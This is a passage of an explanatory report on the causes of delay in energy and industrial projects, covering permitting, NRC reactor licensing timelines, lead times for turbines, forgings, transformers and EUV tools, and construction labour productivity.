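Supporters of reform treat permitting as the main obstacle. The day before President Trump signed the 2026 act, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that funded projects worth over a trillion dollars were "just sitting there because permitting is holding them up", CBS News reports. The US Chamber of Commerce estimates that permitting bottlenecks are delaying $1.5 trillion of infrastructure investment, according to Contractor's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 Hopes to Modernize Federal* (2026). Such totals can overstate the effect of permitting, because a project that lacks a permit may also lack a customer, a grid connection or a turbine, and would then not start even if it got the permit.

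The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of “Delays”* argues the opposite from a review of more than 40 documents. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service study in which factors outside the NEPA process caused delay 68 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the agency. It also cites a 2023 study of the Forest Service in which environmental assessments and impact statements took about one fifth of the total planned implementation time.

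Neither figure rules out large savings from faster approval. Permits took 18 of the 78 months (23 percent) at the invented plant, but instant permits would have brought production forward by the full 18 months because nothing else could proceed without them. The centre also lists causes of delay outside NEPA, including compliance with other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, and poor coordination between authorities. A developer held up by either is still waiting for approval. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because one is mostly discussing permitting as a whole and the other a single statute.

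The time that faster review would save depends on what else a project is waiting for. Zapatka and Landau, who did not test whether NEPA causes delay, note that about 95 percent of installed US solar capacity is on private land, where most projects need no NEPA decision. For those projects, the grid queue is more likely to be the bottleneck than federal review. A mine or transmission line on federal land cannot start construction until the agency decides, so the review is the limiting step unless financing or another permit takes longer. At SunZia, the review was the limiting step until January 2015. The developer then had federal approval but could not build the line for another six years.

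## Licensing of nuclear reactors

A nuclear plant in the United States needs a safety licence as well as an environmental review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles both, usually at the same time. Applicants can choose among three licensing routes, each known by its part number in the federal code.

### Three routes to a licence

Under Part 50, the oldest route, the owner first applies for a construction permit, submitting a report on the site's environment and a preliminary safety analysis, which describes the design and how the reactor would behave in an accident. The permit lets the owner build the plant. To run it, the owner needs an operating licence, for which it submits a final safety analysis of the plant as built. The commissioners authorised a permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled Kemmerer plant in Wyoming in March 2026. They wrote in their order that the decision "does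 not constitute approval of the design", according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. An owner can therefore start building while its engineers finish the design, but the NRC may later require changes to a plant that already exists.

Part 52 settles more of the safety questions before construction. A reactor vendor asks the NRC to certify a standard design, and a utility that wants to build it applies for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The utility does not have to show again that the certified design is safe (Federal Register, 2011). However, the vendor has to finish much more of the design before it applies, and later changes can need the NRC's consent. According to the NRC, Westinghouse and the owner identified design changes that required licence amendments during construction of two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

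Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than the older routes and easier to apply to reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. An 18-month review that began on the day Part 53 took effect would not end until late 2027, so there is no record yet of how long reviews under it take.

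### Who holds the clock

A developer can spend years discussing its design with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it applies. NRC staff then check whether the application is complete enough to accept, and most official schedules start when they accept it. The staff inspect the developer's calculations and send written questions. While the developer prepares an answer, the staff can work on other chapters of their evaluation but cannot finish the one in question. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel, examines the staff's evaluation, and the commissioners make the final decision on a permit, a combined licence or a certification.

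The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* gives the review dates for the first small reactor from the American company NuScale, which applied in January 2017.

| Stage | Finished | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance check | March 2017 | 2.5 |
| Preliminary evaluation and questions | April 2018 | 13 |
| Evaluation with open issues, and the committee's review of it | July 2019 | 15 |
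| Evaluation with no open issues | December 2019 | 5 |
| Committee's review of that evaluation | July 2020 | 7.5 |
| Final evaluation | August 2020 | 1 |

These stages include work by both the regulator and the applicant. NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) reports that the staff proposed that NuScale answer each question within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60 days and met that target about 70 percent of the time. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest issues and delayed chapters on how the reactor would behave in an accident. If one issue took four rounds of questions, the staff would wait eight months for 60-day answers, compared with four months for 30-day answers.

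The regulator also causes delays. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, complains in *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) that applicants often wait months to learn whether an answer is good enough.

Westinghouse applied in May 2007 to amend the certified design of its AP1000 reactor, partly to supply details it had left for later and partly to address the impact of a large aircraft. The NRC took almost eight months to accept the application. According to the NRC's *Issued Design Certification*, Westinghouse sent revised design documents in September 2008, December 2010 and June 2011. The NRC staff finished their review 53 days after the last revision. The design documents were therefore still changing for four of the 4.6 years that the amendment took, although some changes may have responded to the staff's own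 questions.

### How long the reviews took

The times in the table run from the filing of the application, so they include the acceptance check but not earlier discussions. The ESBWR is a large boiling-water reactor from GE Hitachi, and Hermes is a small test reactor that Kairos Power is building in Tennessee.

| Reactor | Decision | Filed | Decided | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 | Certification | March 2002 | January 2006 | 3.8 |
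| AP1000 | Amended certification | May 2007 | December 2011 | 4.6 |
| ESBWR | Certification | August 2005 | October 2014 | 9.1 |
| NuScale US600 | Final safety evaluation | January 2017 | August 2020 | 3.6 |
| NuScale US600 | Certification | January 2017 | January 2023 | 6.0 |
| NuScale US460 | Standard design approval | December 2022 | May 2025 | 2.4 |
| Kairos Hermes | Construction permit | September 2021 | December 2023 | 2.2 |
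| TerraPower Kemmerer | Construction permit | March 2024 | March 2026 | About 2 |
| EPR, United Kingdom | Generic design assessment | 2007 | December 2012 | More than 5 |

The Nuclear Energy Institute puts the AP1000's certification at 8.4 years, excluding the 16 months between the first certification and the application to amend it. Almost ten years passed from the first filing to the amended certification.

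Permits look fast compared with certifications partly because they resolve fewer questions. A certification is also a federal regulation, which the NRC has to draft, publish for comment and adopt. For the US600, that took 29 months after the engineers finished their evaluation. NuScale avoided this step with the US460, a more powerful version of the same reactor, by applying for a standard design approval, which NRC staff can grant without writing a regulation.

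The two NuScale reviews can be compared up to the final safety evaluation. The first took 41 months from acceptance of the application, and the second took about 22. Power Magazine dates the second acceptance to July 2023, and NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Documents* dates the evaluation to 22 May 2025. The staff already knew the basic design by the second review, so the difference is some evidence of learning.

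Britain's regulators assess a design before anyone applies for a licence to build it at a particular site. They gave the EPR, a large French reactor, interim acceptance in December 2011 with 31 issues outstanding, and the designers needed another year to resolve them. In the United States, the EPR's vendor applied for certification in December 2007. That review stopped in February 2015 without a decision, after 7.2 years and $82.6 million in Nuclear Regulatory Commission fees, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. The American review covered a different version of the design under different rules, so the difference in review times is weak evidence of which regulator works faster.

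### Hours billed and licences left unused

According to the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025), six completed design certifications each took NRC staff between 108,000 and 257,104 hours, an average of 179,395. At 1,800 hours a year, the average is about 100 years of one person's work, or four years for a team of 25. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, that time would cost about $57 million. Combined licences took an average of 89,261 hours. These figures exclude discussions before the application and all of the applicant's own work.

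NRC staff asked 2,317 questions about the ABWR, a design submitted in 1987, and 7,345 about the ESBWR. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that much of this questioning went beyond what a finding of safety requires. The NRC's review of the NuScale case partly supports this view. It found that reviewers did not always know how much their topic mattered to the reactor's overall risk, and that some spent more effort than the risk justified. Software that read applications and checked calculations could greatly reduce the hours spent on review, but it could not shorten the waits for test results or a revised design.

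Some designs still had no buyer after approval. By 2022 the NRC had completed combined licence reviews for 14 reactors, but owners have finished only the two at Vogtle. Nobody has built an ESBWR. NuScale had designed the US460 mainly for a project in Idaho, which was cancelled in November 2023 when the participating utilities withdrew over rising costs. The NRC approved the design 18 months later. A faster review would not have led to a plant there unless it had also lowered the cost.

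The newest construction permits may also go unused for a while. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, received one in September 2026 for a small reactor at Clinch River but has not set a construction date, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The chemical company Dow received one in November for four gas-cooled reactors at its Long Mott project in Texas. Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026) reports that Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and a final one later.

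### The 18-month limit

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to make reactor licensing cheaper and quicker. C3 News Magazine, which favours the reforms, says the act directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to lower its fees, strengthen its ability to review new technologies and simplify approval at existing plants and former industrial sites. The lower hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors took effect in October 2025.

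*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which President Trump issued in May 2025 as Executive Order 14300, requires the NRC to make a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type. The NRC must enforce the limit by capping the fees it can collect for a review. The 18 months begin with "the first required step in the regulatory process", which could mean either the filing or the acceptance of an application.

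That choice matters for the three power-reactor permits of 2026.

| Plant | Months from filing to permit | Months from acceptance to permit | Months scheduled at acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer | About 24 | 22 | 27 |
| Clinch River | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Long Mott | About 20 | 17 | 18 |

Clinch River met the limit on both counts, while Long Mott met it only when counted from acceptance. Kemmerer missed it on both, although its review was already a year old when the president signed the order. TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* reports 18 months for Kemmerer, but that covers only the time to the end of the staff's review. The safety evaluation is dated December 2025 (NRC, 2026), and the commissioners did not authorise the permit until March. The environmental statement was ready in October, so finishing it sooner would not have brought the permit forward.

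None of these reviews tests the whole limit, because all three plants still need operating licences. The figures also leave out years of preparation. NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site Application* dates the early discussions from February 2022 to April 2025. The construction permit came 55 months after the first of them, and the formal review took only about a quarter of that time. TVA already held an early site permit, which had settled many questions about the location, and the reactor's design borrows from the ESBWR. A shorter deadline could lead the NRC and developers to do more of the work before the formal review begins, as agencies can with environmental reviews.

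### Experience and pressure

TerraPower attributes the speed of the Kemmerer review to its complete application, its quick answers and the NRC staff's dedication, as well as to Congress and the president's orders. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* adds that the company put the turbines and heat storage in a separate part of the plant, so the staff could largely limit their safety review to the reactor. TerraPower's application ran to 14,000 pages and followed years of meetings with the NRC.

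The order cannot explain all of the improvement. The NRC approved the US460 six days after the president signed the order, and had issued the Hermes permit in 2023. But schedules then shortened further. In July 2025, the NRC moved its target for Kemmerer from August 2026 to the end of 2025, according to American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. American Nuclear Society's *TVA files for Clinch River SMR construction permit* reports that the agency expected the Clinch River review to take about two and a half years, but by the time it accepted the application the estimate was 17 months. Experience probably made faster reviews possible, and political pressure then led the agency to promise them.

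This speed may not last if experienced staff account for much of it. The order also calls for staff cuts at the agency, according to State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 14300*, while developers are filing more applications.

A fixed deadline may lead reviewers who run out of time to accept a weak answer. The fee cap strengthens that incentive, because the NRC could not charge the applicant for extra hours spent on a difficult problem. NuScale's first review had several such problems, including whether the emergency cooling system could redistribute boron, which absorbs neutrons, in a way that restarted the chain reaction. An 18-month limit would have expired in September 2018, ten months before the staff finished a stage of the review that still left issues open. The staff could have met the limit by rejecting the application, but they would have had to decide before settling the hardest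 questions.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the agency can do rigorous reviews on predictable timelines. In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, he argues that engineers understand reactors far better than when the agency wrote its older rules, and have better tools for analysing them. An early finish does not by itself show that a review was careless, especially when the design is familiar. None of the three plants is operating yet, so there are no operating safety records by which to judge the reviews. The staff will have another chance to find mistakes when they review the operating licence applications.

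### Tests that take years

Whichever licensing route it takes, a developer has to show that each safety feature works. For a new cooling system, engineers may build a scale model, heat it with electricity and then cut the flow or open a valve to imitate an accident. A test may last only hours, but the team first has to design, build and calibrate the rig. If the results differ from the computer model, the team may have to change the design and test again.

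NuScale applied before it had finished testing a valve that stops the emergency cooling system from opening by accident. The tests led to many design changes during the review, and NuScale and the regulator had to spend time they had not planned for. Faster analysis would have shortened the work after each test and might have revealed some of the faults earlier, but NuScale would still have had to build and test the hardware.

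New fuel takes longer because it has to spend time inside a reactor. Engineers measure its use by burn-up, the energy it has released per tonne, and the irradiation time follows from a simple formula:

days of irradiation = burn-up ÷ (power per tonne × share of the time the reactor runs)

Suppose a fuel must reach 60,000 megawatt-days per tonne. This would take about 4.6 years in a power plant that produces 40 megawatts per tonne and runs 90 percent of the time, and about 3.4 years in a test reactor that produces twice the power per tonne but runs only 60 percent of the time. Raising the power further would save more time, but it could also make the fuel hotter than it would be in the power plant, so the results might not apply.

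These invented numbers are close to real experience. Long Mott's reactors will use TRISO fuel, which consists of tiny uranium kernels in protective coatings. In the US government's first major test of the fuel's modern version, at Idaho National Laboratory, the fuel accumulated 620 days at full power between December 2006 and November 2009. Researchers then spent several more years examining it behind heavy shielding and heating samples to accident temperatures.

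A developer can avoid much of this wait by choosing a fuel that others have already tested. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes a proposed rule that would let applicants reuse some earlier federal design approvals and tests. A developer that needs a new fuel can test it while engineers design the plant and, under Part 50, even during construction, because the NRC can allow some research to remain unfinished until the plant operates. If irradiation takes 3.4 years, examination takes one and the rest of the project takes ten, a fuel test that starts on the first day could finish 5.6 years late without delaying the plant. If the rest of the project took only four years, the plant would be finished about five months before the fuel results were ready.

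## Waiting times for turbines, forgings, transformers and lithography tools

At the invented plant, the main machine arrived 36 months after the owner ordered it. A delivery time like this consists of the time the order waits in the queue behind earlier orders and the time the factory takes to make the machine.

Suppose a factory ships ten machines a year, each machine takes a year to build, and customers have already ordered 40. A new order will ship in about four years:

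wait = orders ahead ÷ annual output

The 40 machines include those already on the factory floor, so the four-year wait is three years in the queue and one year of manufacture. If engineers learned to build each machine in six months but the factory still shipped only ten a year, the new customer would still wait four years, three and a half of them in the queue. The wait gets shorter only if the factory ships more machines a year or earlier customers cancel.

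### The queue for gas turbines

The American manufacturer GE Vernova had 122 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines under contract at the end of September 2026, according to the financial news service Zonebourse (2026). This total includes firm orders and slot reservations, for which customers make a down payment to hold a place in a later year's production. The company's factories had just reached an output of about 20 GW a year. At that rate, filling the contracts would take about 6.1 years, so a turbine ordered then would ship near the end of 2032.

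GE Vernova plans to raise output to 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to its *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026). The table assumes the same output in 2029 as in 2028.

| Period | Output, GW | Total since September 2026, GW |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 5 | 5 |
| 2027 | 20 | 25 |
| 2028 | 24 | 49 |
| 2029 | 24 | 73 |
| 2030 | 30 | 103 |
| 2031 | 30 | 133 |

Under this plan, the factories would ship the last of the 122 GW in August 2031, and a new customer would wait about 4.9 years. This fits the company's July forecast that it would sell more than half of its 2031 output by the end of 2026.

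The calculation is only a rough guide because customers reserve turbines for particular years, so one who finds an unsold slot in 2029 will get a turbine before one with a slot in 2031. Some reservations may also never become orders, since GE Vernova converts a reservation into an order only when the project has a firm schedule, including for its gas pipeline and construction contractor. At the end of June, 63 of the 116 GW under contract were reservations. Counting only the 53 GW of firm orders, the wait at 20 GW a year would have been 2.7 years instead of 5.8. Small and large turbines are also different products, so orders for one do not always delay orders for the other.

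The amount under contract has nearly doubled in a year, from the 62 GW that GE Vernova (2025) reported for September 2025. The wait has grown much less, from 5.2 years of output, when the factories were shipping about 3 GW a quarter, to 6.1 years now. New contracts still exceed shipments. The total rose by 6 GW in the third quarter of 2026, so if the factories shipped the planned 5 GW, customers must have signed for about 11 GW.

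GE Vernova's two main rivals are Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. TGI Solar Power Group (2026) reports backlogs of 69 GW for a European maker and 35 GW of large turbines for a Japanese one, evidently these two companies. It puts the world's manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year. TGI runs a turbine exchange and benefits from talk of a shortage, and the makers may define backlog differently.

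### How lead times have changed since 2021

The average lead time for a gas turbine rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in The Vanguard USA (2026). The same article summarises a report on a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the laboratory announced on 30 October 2026. Market analysis presented at the workshop put lead times for some large turbines above five years. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit power-industry research organisation, also gives more than five years for large turbines, but 18 to 36 months for smaller ones.

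EPRI Journal's *Tackling Supply Chain Challenges with Advanced Manufacturing* (2025) quotes Wood Mackenzie's figures for transformers. The highest turbine estimate in the table comes from the Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production* (2025).

| Equipment | Earlier lead time | Recent lead time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines, average | About 2 years (2021) | Almost 5 years (2025) | Wood Mackenzie |
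| Gas turbines | 2–3 years | Up to 7 years (2025) | Department of Energy |
| Large gas turbines | – | More than 5 years (2026) | EPRI |
| Transformers, average | 50 weeks (2021) | 120 weeks (2024) | Wood Mackenzie |
| Large transformers | – | 80–210 weeks (2024) | Wood Mackenzie |

Turbines have changed little since 2021, so most of the three years added to the wait since then is probably queueing, either at the turbine factory or at its suppliers. The two-year wait in 2021 must have included some queueing too, so it is a rough upper limit on the time it takes to make a turbine.

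Noble counts about 100 GW of turbine orders worldwide in 2025. If factories could make only 60 to 70 GW that year, orders exceeded output by 30 to 40 GW, or about half a year's production. If the wait grows by half a year every year, a developer that orders six months earlier gets its turbine about nine months earlier. Faster front-end engineering could help a developer order earlier, although many already reserve a slot before they finish the design. If every developer ordered six months earlier, none would move up the queue. Wood Mackenzie expects lead times to start falling by 2027 as new capacity opens.

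### Rotor forgings and single-crystal blades

Turbine factories must themselves wait for parts. In POWER Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*, two EPRI experts name rotor forgings and the blades in the hottest part of the turbine as the main bottlenecks.

The rotor is the turbine's spinning shaft and discs. To forge it, a steelworks melts the alloy, removes gas and impurities, and casts an ingot weighing many tonnes. A press squeezes the hot ingot into shape, closing internal voids and refining the metal's grain. The piece then needs heat treatment and machining. Extra staff cannot shorten the cooling, because thick steel can crack if it cools too fast. Inspectors scan the piece with ultrasound, because a disc with a hidden crack could burst at 3,000 revolutions a minute.

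The hottest turbine blades work in gas that can be hotter than their metal's melting point, and survive because cooling air flows through passages inside them. A foundry makes a ceramic core in the shape of these passages, moulds wax around it and coats the wax with more ceramic. It then melts out the wax and pours in a nickel alloy under vacuum. The mould moves slowly out of the furnace so that the metal solidifies from one end, where a narrow spiral lets only one crystal grow into the blade. A single crystal has no grain boundaries, which weaken ordinary metal under load at high temperature.

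DDM Systems, which sells 3D-printed ceramic moulds, estimates that a set of 40 such blades takes 60 to 90 weeks to make by conventional methods and that only 40 percent of castings are usable. It claims that its moulds raise this share to 90 percent. If so, a foundry could get more than twice as many good blades from the same furnaces. The company also advertises cutting the time to "days", but its founder says only that the moulds are ready for pouring within days. The blades would still need casting, heat treatment, coating and inspection.

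Few firms make either part, because the equipment is expensive and much of the skill comes from years of failed castings and forgings. EPRI's experts point out that many of the large forges already supply several turbine makers. A turbine maker that signs up a rival's forge may therefore get its rotors sooner only by making the rival wait. Turbine makers also compete with aircraft-engine companies for castings. Aviation Week's *Why GE Aerospace’s CPP Acquisition Could Be a Masterstroke* calls investment castings, the type used for blades, one of the most critical bottlenecks in gas turbine manufacturing. Buying a foundry secures its output for the new owner but does not by itself increase capacity.

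A new supplier has to qualify by proving to the turbine maker that its parts are consistently good enough. According to EPRI's experts, the time this takes depends heavily on the turbine maker, the supplier and the part, and qualifying is harder for single-crystal blades. A hypothetical foundry might need nine months to produce acceptable trial blades. Engineers would then hold samples under load at high temperature for 10,000 hours, almost 14 months, and a power plant would then run the first set for a year. The foundry would qualify after nearly three years. Better simulation might reduce the number of trial castings, but it could shorten the 10,000-hour test only if the engineers were willing to extrapolate from shorter, hotter tests.

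### Reactor vessels

A reactor's pressure vessel holds the fuel and the hot, high-pressure water around it. Vessel makers prefer to build it from a few large forged rings, because every weld between smaller pieces needs inspection for as long as the plant operates. The largest rings require ingots of about 500 to 600 tonnes and a press that can exert about 14,000 tonnes of force or more.

Only a few companies, mainly in Japan, China, South Korea and Russia, have presses large enough to forge every piece of the biggest nuclear reactor vessels. The best known is Japan Steel Works. Forges in France and Britain have made other large nuclear parts with smaller presses.

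A forge needs more than a press to qualify to make reactor parts. In 2015, France's nuclear regulator announced that the top and bottom of the reactor vessel at Flamanville 3, both made at the Le Creusot forge, contained zones with too much carbon, which makes steel less tough. The vessel was already in the reactor building. After more than two years of tests and analysis, the regulator decided that the plant could use the vessel, but it required the owner to replace the top later.

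Design can reduce the need for the largest presses. Older vessels were often made from bent plates with more welds, and many small reactors need smaller forgings. In 2024, Sheffield Forgemasters in Britain announced that it had used an electron beam to weld a full-size demonstration vessel for a small reactor in under 24 hours. Conventional methods can take a year. The faster method saves time only after the pieces have been forged.

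### Large transformers

Makers build most large transformers to order. A utility specifies the voltages, the power rating, the permitted losses and often the size that will fit on the site, and engineers design the transformer to match. Workers stack thin sheets of special steel to form the core and wind insulated copper around it, partly by hand. An oven then dries the insulation under vacuum, sometimes for days, because moisture could cause a short circuit. The maker fills the tank with oil and tests the transformer at high voltage. If it fails, workers may have to take it apart.

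Transformers could be designed faster, and utilities could skip much of the design work by agreeing on standard models. But the average lead time, including design, was only 50 weeks in 2021. The later increase of 70 weeks probably comes mainly from waits for factory space, materials and components.

Some customers can avoid a factory's backlog by ordering from another country. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova took $800 million of American transformer orders that it will fill from its factories around the world. It could do this only after taking full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec. A buyer without such a supplier has to find a foreign factory that can meet its grid's technical rules, then ship a transformer that may weigh hundreds of tonnes.

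### EUV lithography tools

The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips. It recorded sales of between 40 and 53 a year from 2022 to 2024. If customers had 60 machines on order and ASML shipped 45 a year, the next customer would wait 16 months.

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of tin to make light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors. The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of these mirrors. It has to polish them to within a fraction of a nanometre and needs specialised equipment to measure the result. Hiring more assembly workers would not let ASML ship more EUV machines unless Zeiss also supplied more mirrors.

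Assembly and testing take months, and installation at the chip factory adds more time. During the chip shortage of the early 2020s, ASML shipped some machines before finishing its usual factory tests and completed them at the customer's site. This let customers start using machines earlier without requiring more mirrors. Chip makers can also avoid EUV for some products by making several passes with an older type of machine, which adds manufacturing steps. The Taiwanese company TSMC did this in the first version of its 7-nanometre process.

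### Why makers expand slowly

Makers of turbines and forgings have seen demand fall after earlier booms. American power companies ordered huge numbers of gas turbines around 2000, but orders then collapsed, and demand fell again in the 2010s. In late 2017, General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, and Siemens announced about 6,900, mostly in its power and industrial drive businesses. Much of General Electric's power business is now part of GE Vernova. Japan Steel Works expanded its capacity for nuclear forgings in the late 2000s, shortly before the Fukushima accident of 2011 cut demand for reactors.

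A long order book does not remove this risk. Suppose a maker has five years of orders, a new factory takes three years to build, and the factory must run full for ten years to repay its cost. The existing orders would keep it busy for at most two of those ten years, and the rest would depend on orders not yet placed.

Manufacturers also have less reason to hurry when prices are rising. GE Vernova priced its turbine orders in the first half of 2026 more than 20 percent above those of late 2025. Chief executive Scott Strazik told investors he considered the industry's planned capacity for large turbines well balanced with demand over the next five to six years, though that capacity may come too late for a developer that needs power in 2028.

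GE Vernova has therefore mostly added machines inside its existing factories. It had installed 325 by July 2026 and planned to reach about 400 by the end of the year. It began hiring a year before the extra capacity opened so new workers could train beside experienced ones. These measures helped raise output from about 12 GW a year to 20, so a maker with spare floor space and willing suppliers can expand fairly quickly. The next increase is smaller and depends on castings and forgings due in 2027 for turbines shipping in 2028.

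New competitors can also add supply. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes the return of the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia while the three largest companies expand. How much this helps depends partly on whether Ansaldo has its own sources of forgings and blades or joins the same queues as the other makers.

If its existing buildings are full, a maker needs a new one, with its own site, permits, long-lead equipment and commissioning. If an owner decided in late 2026 to build a forge that took four years to build and three more to qualify, it would deliver its first approved rotor in late 2033. Under GE Vernova's present plan, its factories would by then have shipped everything that was under contract in September 2026. A finished factory may not start making all its products immediately. The electrical equipment maker Trench, which GE Vernova has agreed to buy,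 recently opened a plant in North Carolina, but production of its highest-voltage equipment there is not expected to begin until late 2027.

### Designing around the shortage

An owner can sometimes avoid the queue by choosing a different machine. Aeroderivative turbines, which are based on aircraft engines, are smaller and usually less efficient than the largest power-plant turbines, but they arrive sooner. Strazik gave an example in which the small turbine ships 24 months before the large one and might take six months to commission instead of 18, so it would produce power 36 months earlier. Some of GE Vernova's customers plan to run small turbines until their large ones are ready.

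Other companies convert used jet engines. FTAI Aviation, an engine leasing and repair company, needs 30 to 45 days to convert one, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Capitalistic Innovation Wins Yet Another Round Against Climanistas, Corporatist Grifters, and Doomers!* (Bradley, 2026). Designing the conversion took far longer, about 18 months, even though FTAI kept as much of the original engine as it could. Faster engineering could have brought the first unit to market much sooner, but it would not have increased the number of spare engines. Data centres already compete with utilities for turbines of 30 to 100 megawatts, so a shift to smaller machines could lengthen the wait for those too.

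EPRI and a federal laboratory are studying upgrades that might raise the output of existing turbines by more than 10 percent. At 10 percent, upgrading ten 300-megawatt turbines would add as much capacity as one new turbine of the same size. Owners can also repair worn blades instead of ordering new ones. For new plants, some makers have shipped large turbines without their rotors or blades and installed the missing parts at the site later. This lets other site work continue, but the plant cannot run until the last part arrives.

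Engineers can also redesign a part so that a different factory can make it. The Salt River Project, a utility, needed new wicket gates for an old hydropower plant in the United States. These gates are the movable vanes that control water flow into a turbine. Obtaining the castings took 30 months, partly because no drawings of the old parts existed. According to *Unlocking Big Part Manufacturing for the Energy Sector*, EPRI and its partners made two gates another way, by 3D-printing the vane onto a standard forged steel bar. They chose a similar steel that their supplier already had approval to print. Printing only the vane used about half as much wire as printing the whole part.

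The utility's acceptance criteria included X-rays through the metal's full thickness and destructive strength tests on a sacrificial part. Rotating parts in a hot turbine would face stricter tests. Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Siemens have printed large steam-turbine blades, which run much cooler than the single-crystal blades in a gas turbine.

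## Site works, construction productivity and skilled labour

The site crews at the hypothetical plant had six months of float because the main machine took so long to arrive. If the owner orders the machine early enough, or the plant doesn't need one, the completion date depends on how fast the crews build.

### From earthworks to cables

| Stage | What crews do | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
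| Earthworks | Clear, level and drain the site, dig for foundations, compact the soil | Rain, frost, room for digging machines |
| Foundations | Drive piles, place steel reinforcement, pour concrete | Curing, inspection before each pour |
| Structure | Erect steel or pour walls and floors, lift in large equipment | Crane time, wind, curing |
| Mechanical installation | Set pumps and vessels in place, weld pipes | Working space, skilled welders, weld inspection |
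| Electrical installation | Run cables, connect motors and instruments | Working space, electricians, unfinished mechanical work |

Engineers usually specify concrete by its strength after 28 days, though crews can often build on it sooner. If a tower needs eight pours, one on top of another, and each must harden for five days before the next, the seven waits between pours take 35 days however many people are on site. Cold weather slows hardening unless the crew heats the concrete. Steel frames and factory-cast parts avoid some of these waits.

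A crane lifts one load at a time. If a building needs 3,000 lifts and its crane manages 20 per shift, lifting takes 150 shifts. A second crane helps only if it has firm ground to stand on and the two can swing without colliding, and both have to stop in high wind. Some lifts must also happen in a fixed order. A large vessel may have to go in before the roof closes over it, so a late vessel delays the roof.

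Once the structure is up, crews compete for space. Pipefitters, electricians and insulators need the same narrow corridors, and one trade's scaffolding can block another's work. Inspectors have to check reinforcement before concrete covers it and pipes before insulation does. When technicians X-ray a weld, everyone else has to leave the area because of the radiation, so contractors often schedule this work at night.

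A night shift gives each crew more room and keeps the cranes in use for more hours a day. It also needs its own supervisors and inspectors, and it does not make concrete cure faster.

### Output per worker since 1970

The rest of the site time depends on hours of labour. The hypothetical $1 billion plant needed 3 million hours, which 1,000 people working 2,000 hours a year would complete in 18 months. If each person got 20 percent more done per hour, they would finish in 15 months.

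American construction workers appear to have been getting less done. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) found that the sector's inflation-adjusted value added per full-time-equivalent employee was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. In manufacturing, labour productivity rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020. Capital per construction worker grew slightly faster than in the economy as a whole, so a lack of equipment does not explain the difference.

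The 40 percent decline depends heavily on the adjustment for inflation. From 1970, the official price index for construction rose by 5.47 percent a year and the index for the whole economy by 3.37 percent. Over 50 years, this gap multiplies the price of construction relative to prices overall by about 2.7. If part of the increase paid for better buildings, the official figures count that part as inflation and understate what builders produced. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the economy-wide index instead, the decline disappeared, and construction nearly kept pace with other industries.

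They did not conclude that the construction index was wrong. To check productivity without using prices, they counted houses. Builders completed an average of 2.63 single-family homes per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the five years to 2020. Because the homes were getting bigger, floor area per employee still rose by about 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy.

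Floor area misses other improvements, such as better insulation. Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, estimated their value in three ways and concluded that they add at most 0.5 percentage points a year to the sector's productivity growth. A Goldman Sachs report, summarised by the trade news site Lesprom, cites a further correction of 0.2 points because statisticians use house prices to adjust the output of other buildings. The bank estimates that productivity fell 30 percent between 1970 and 2024, or about 0.7 percent a year. Applying both corrections to the whole period would leave productivity roughly flat, although the larger one covers only the years since about 1990.

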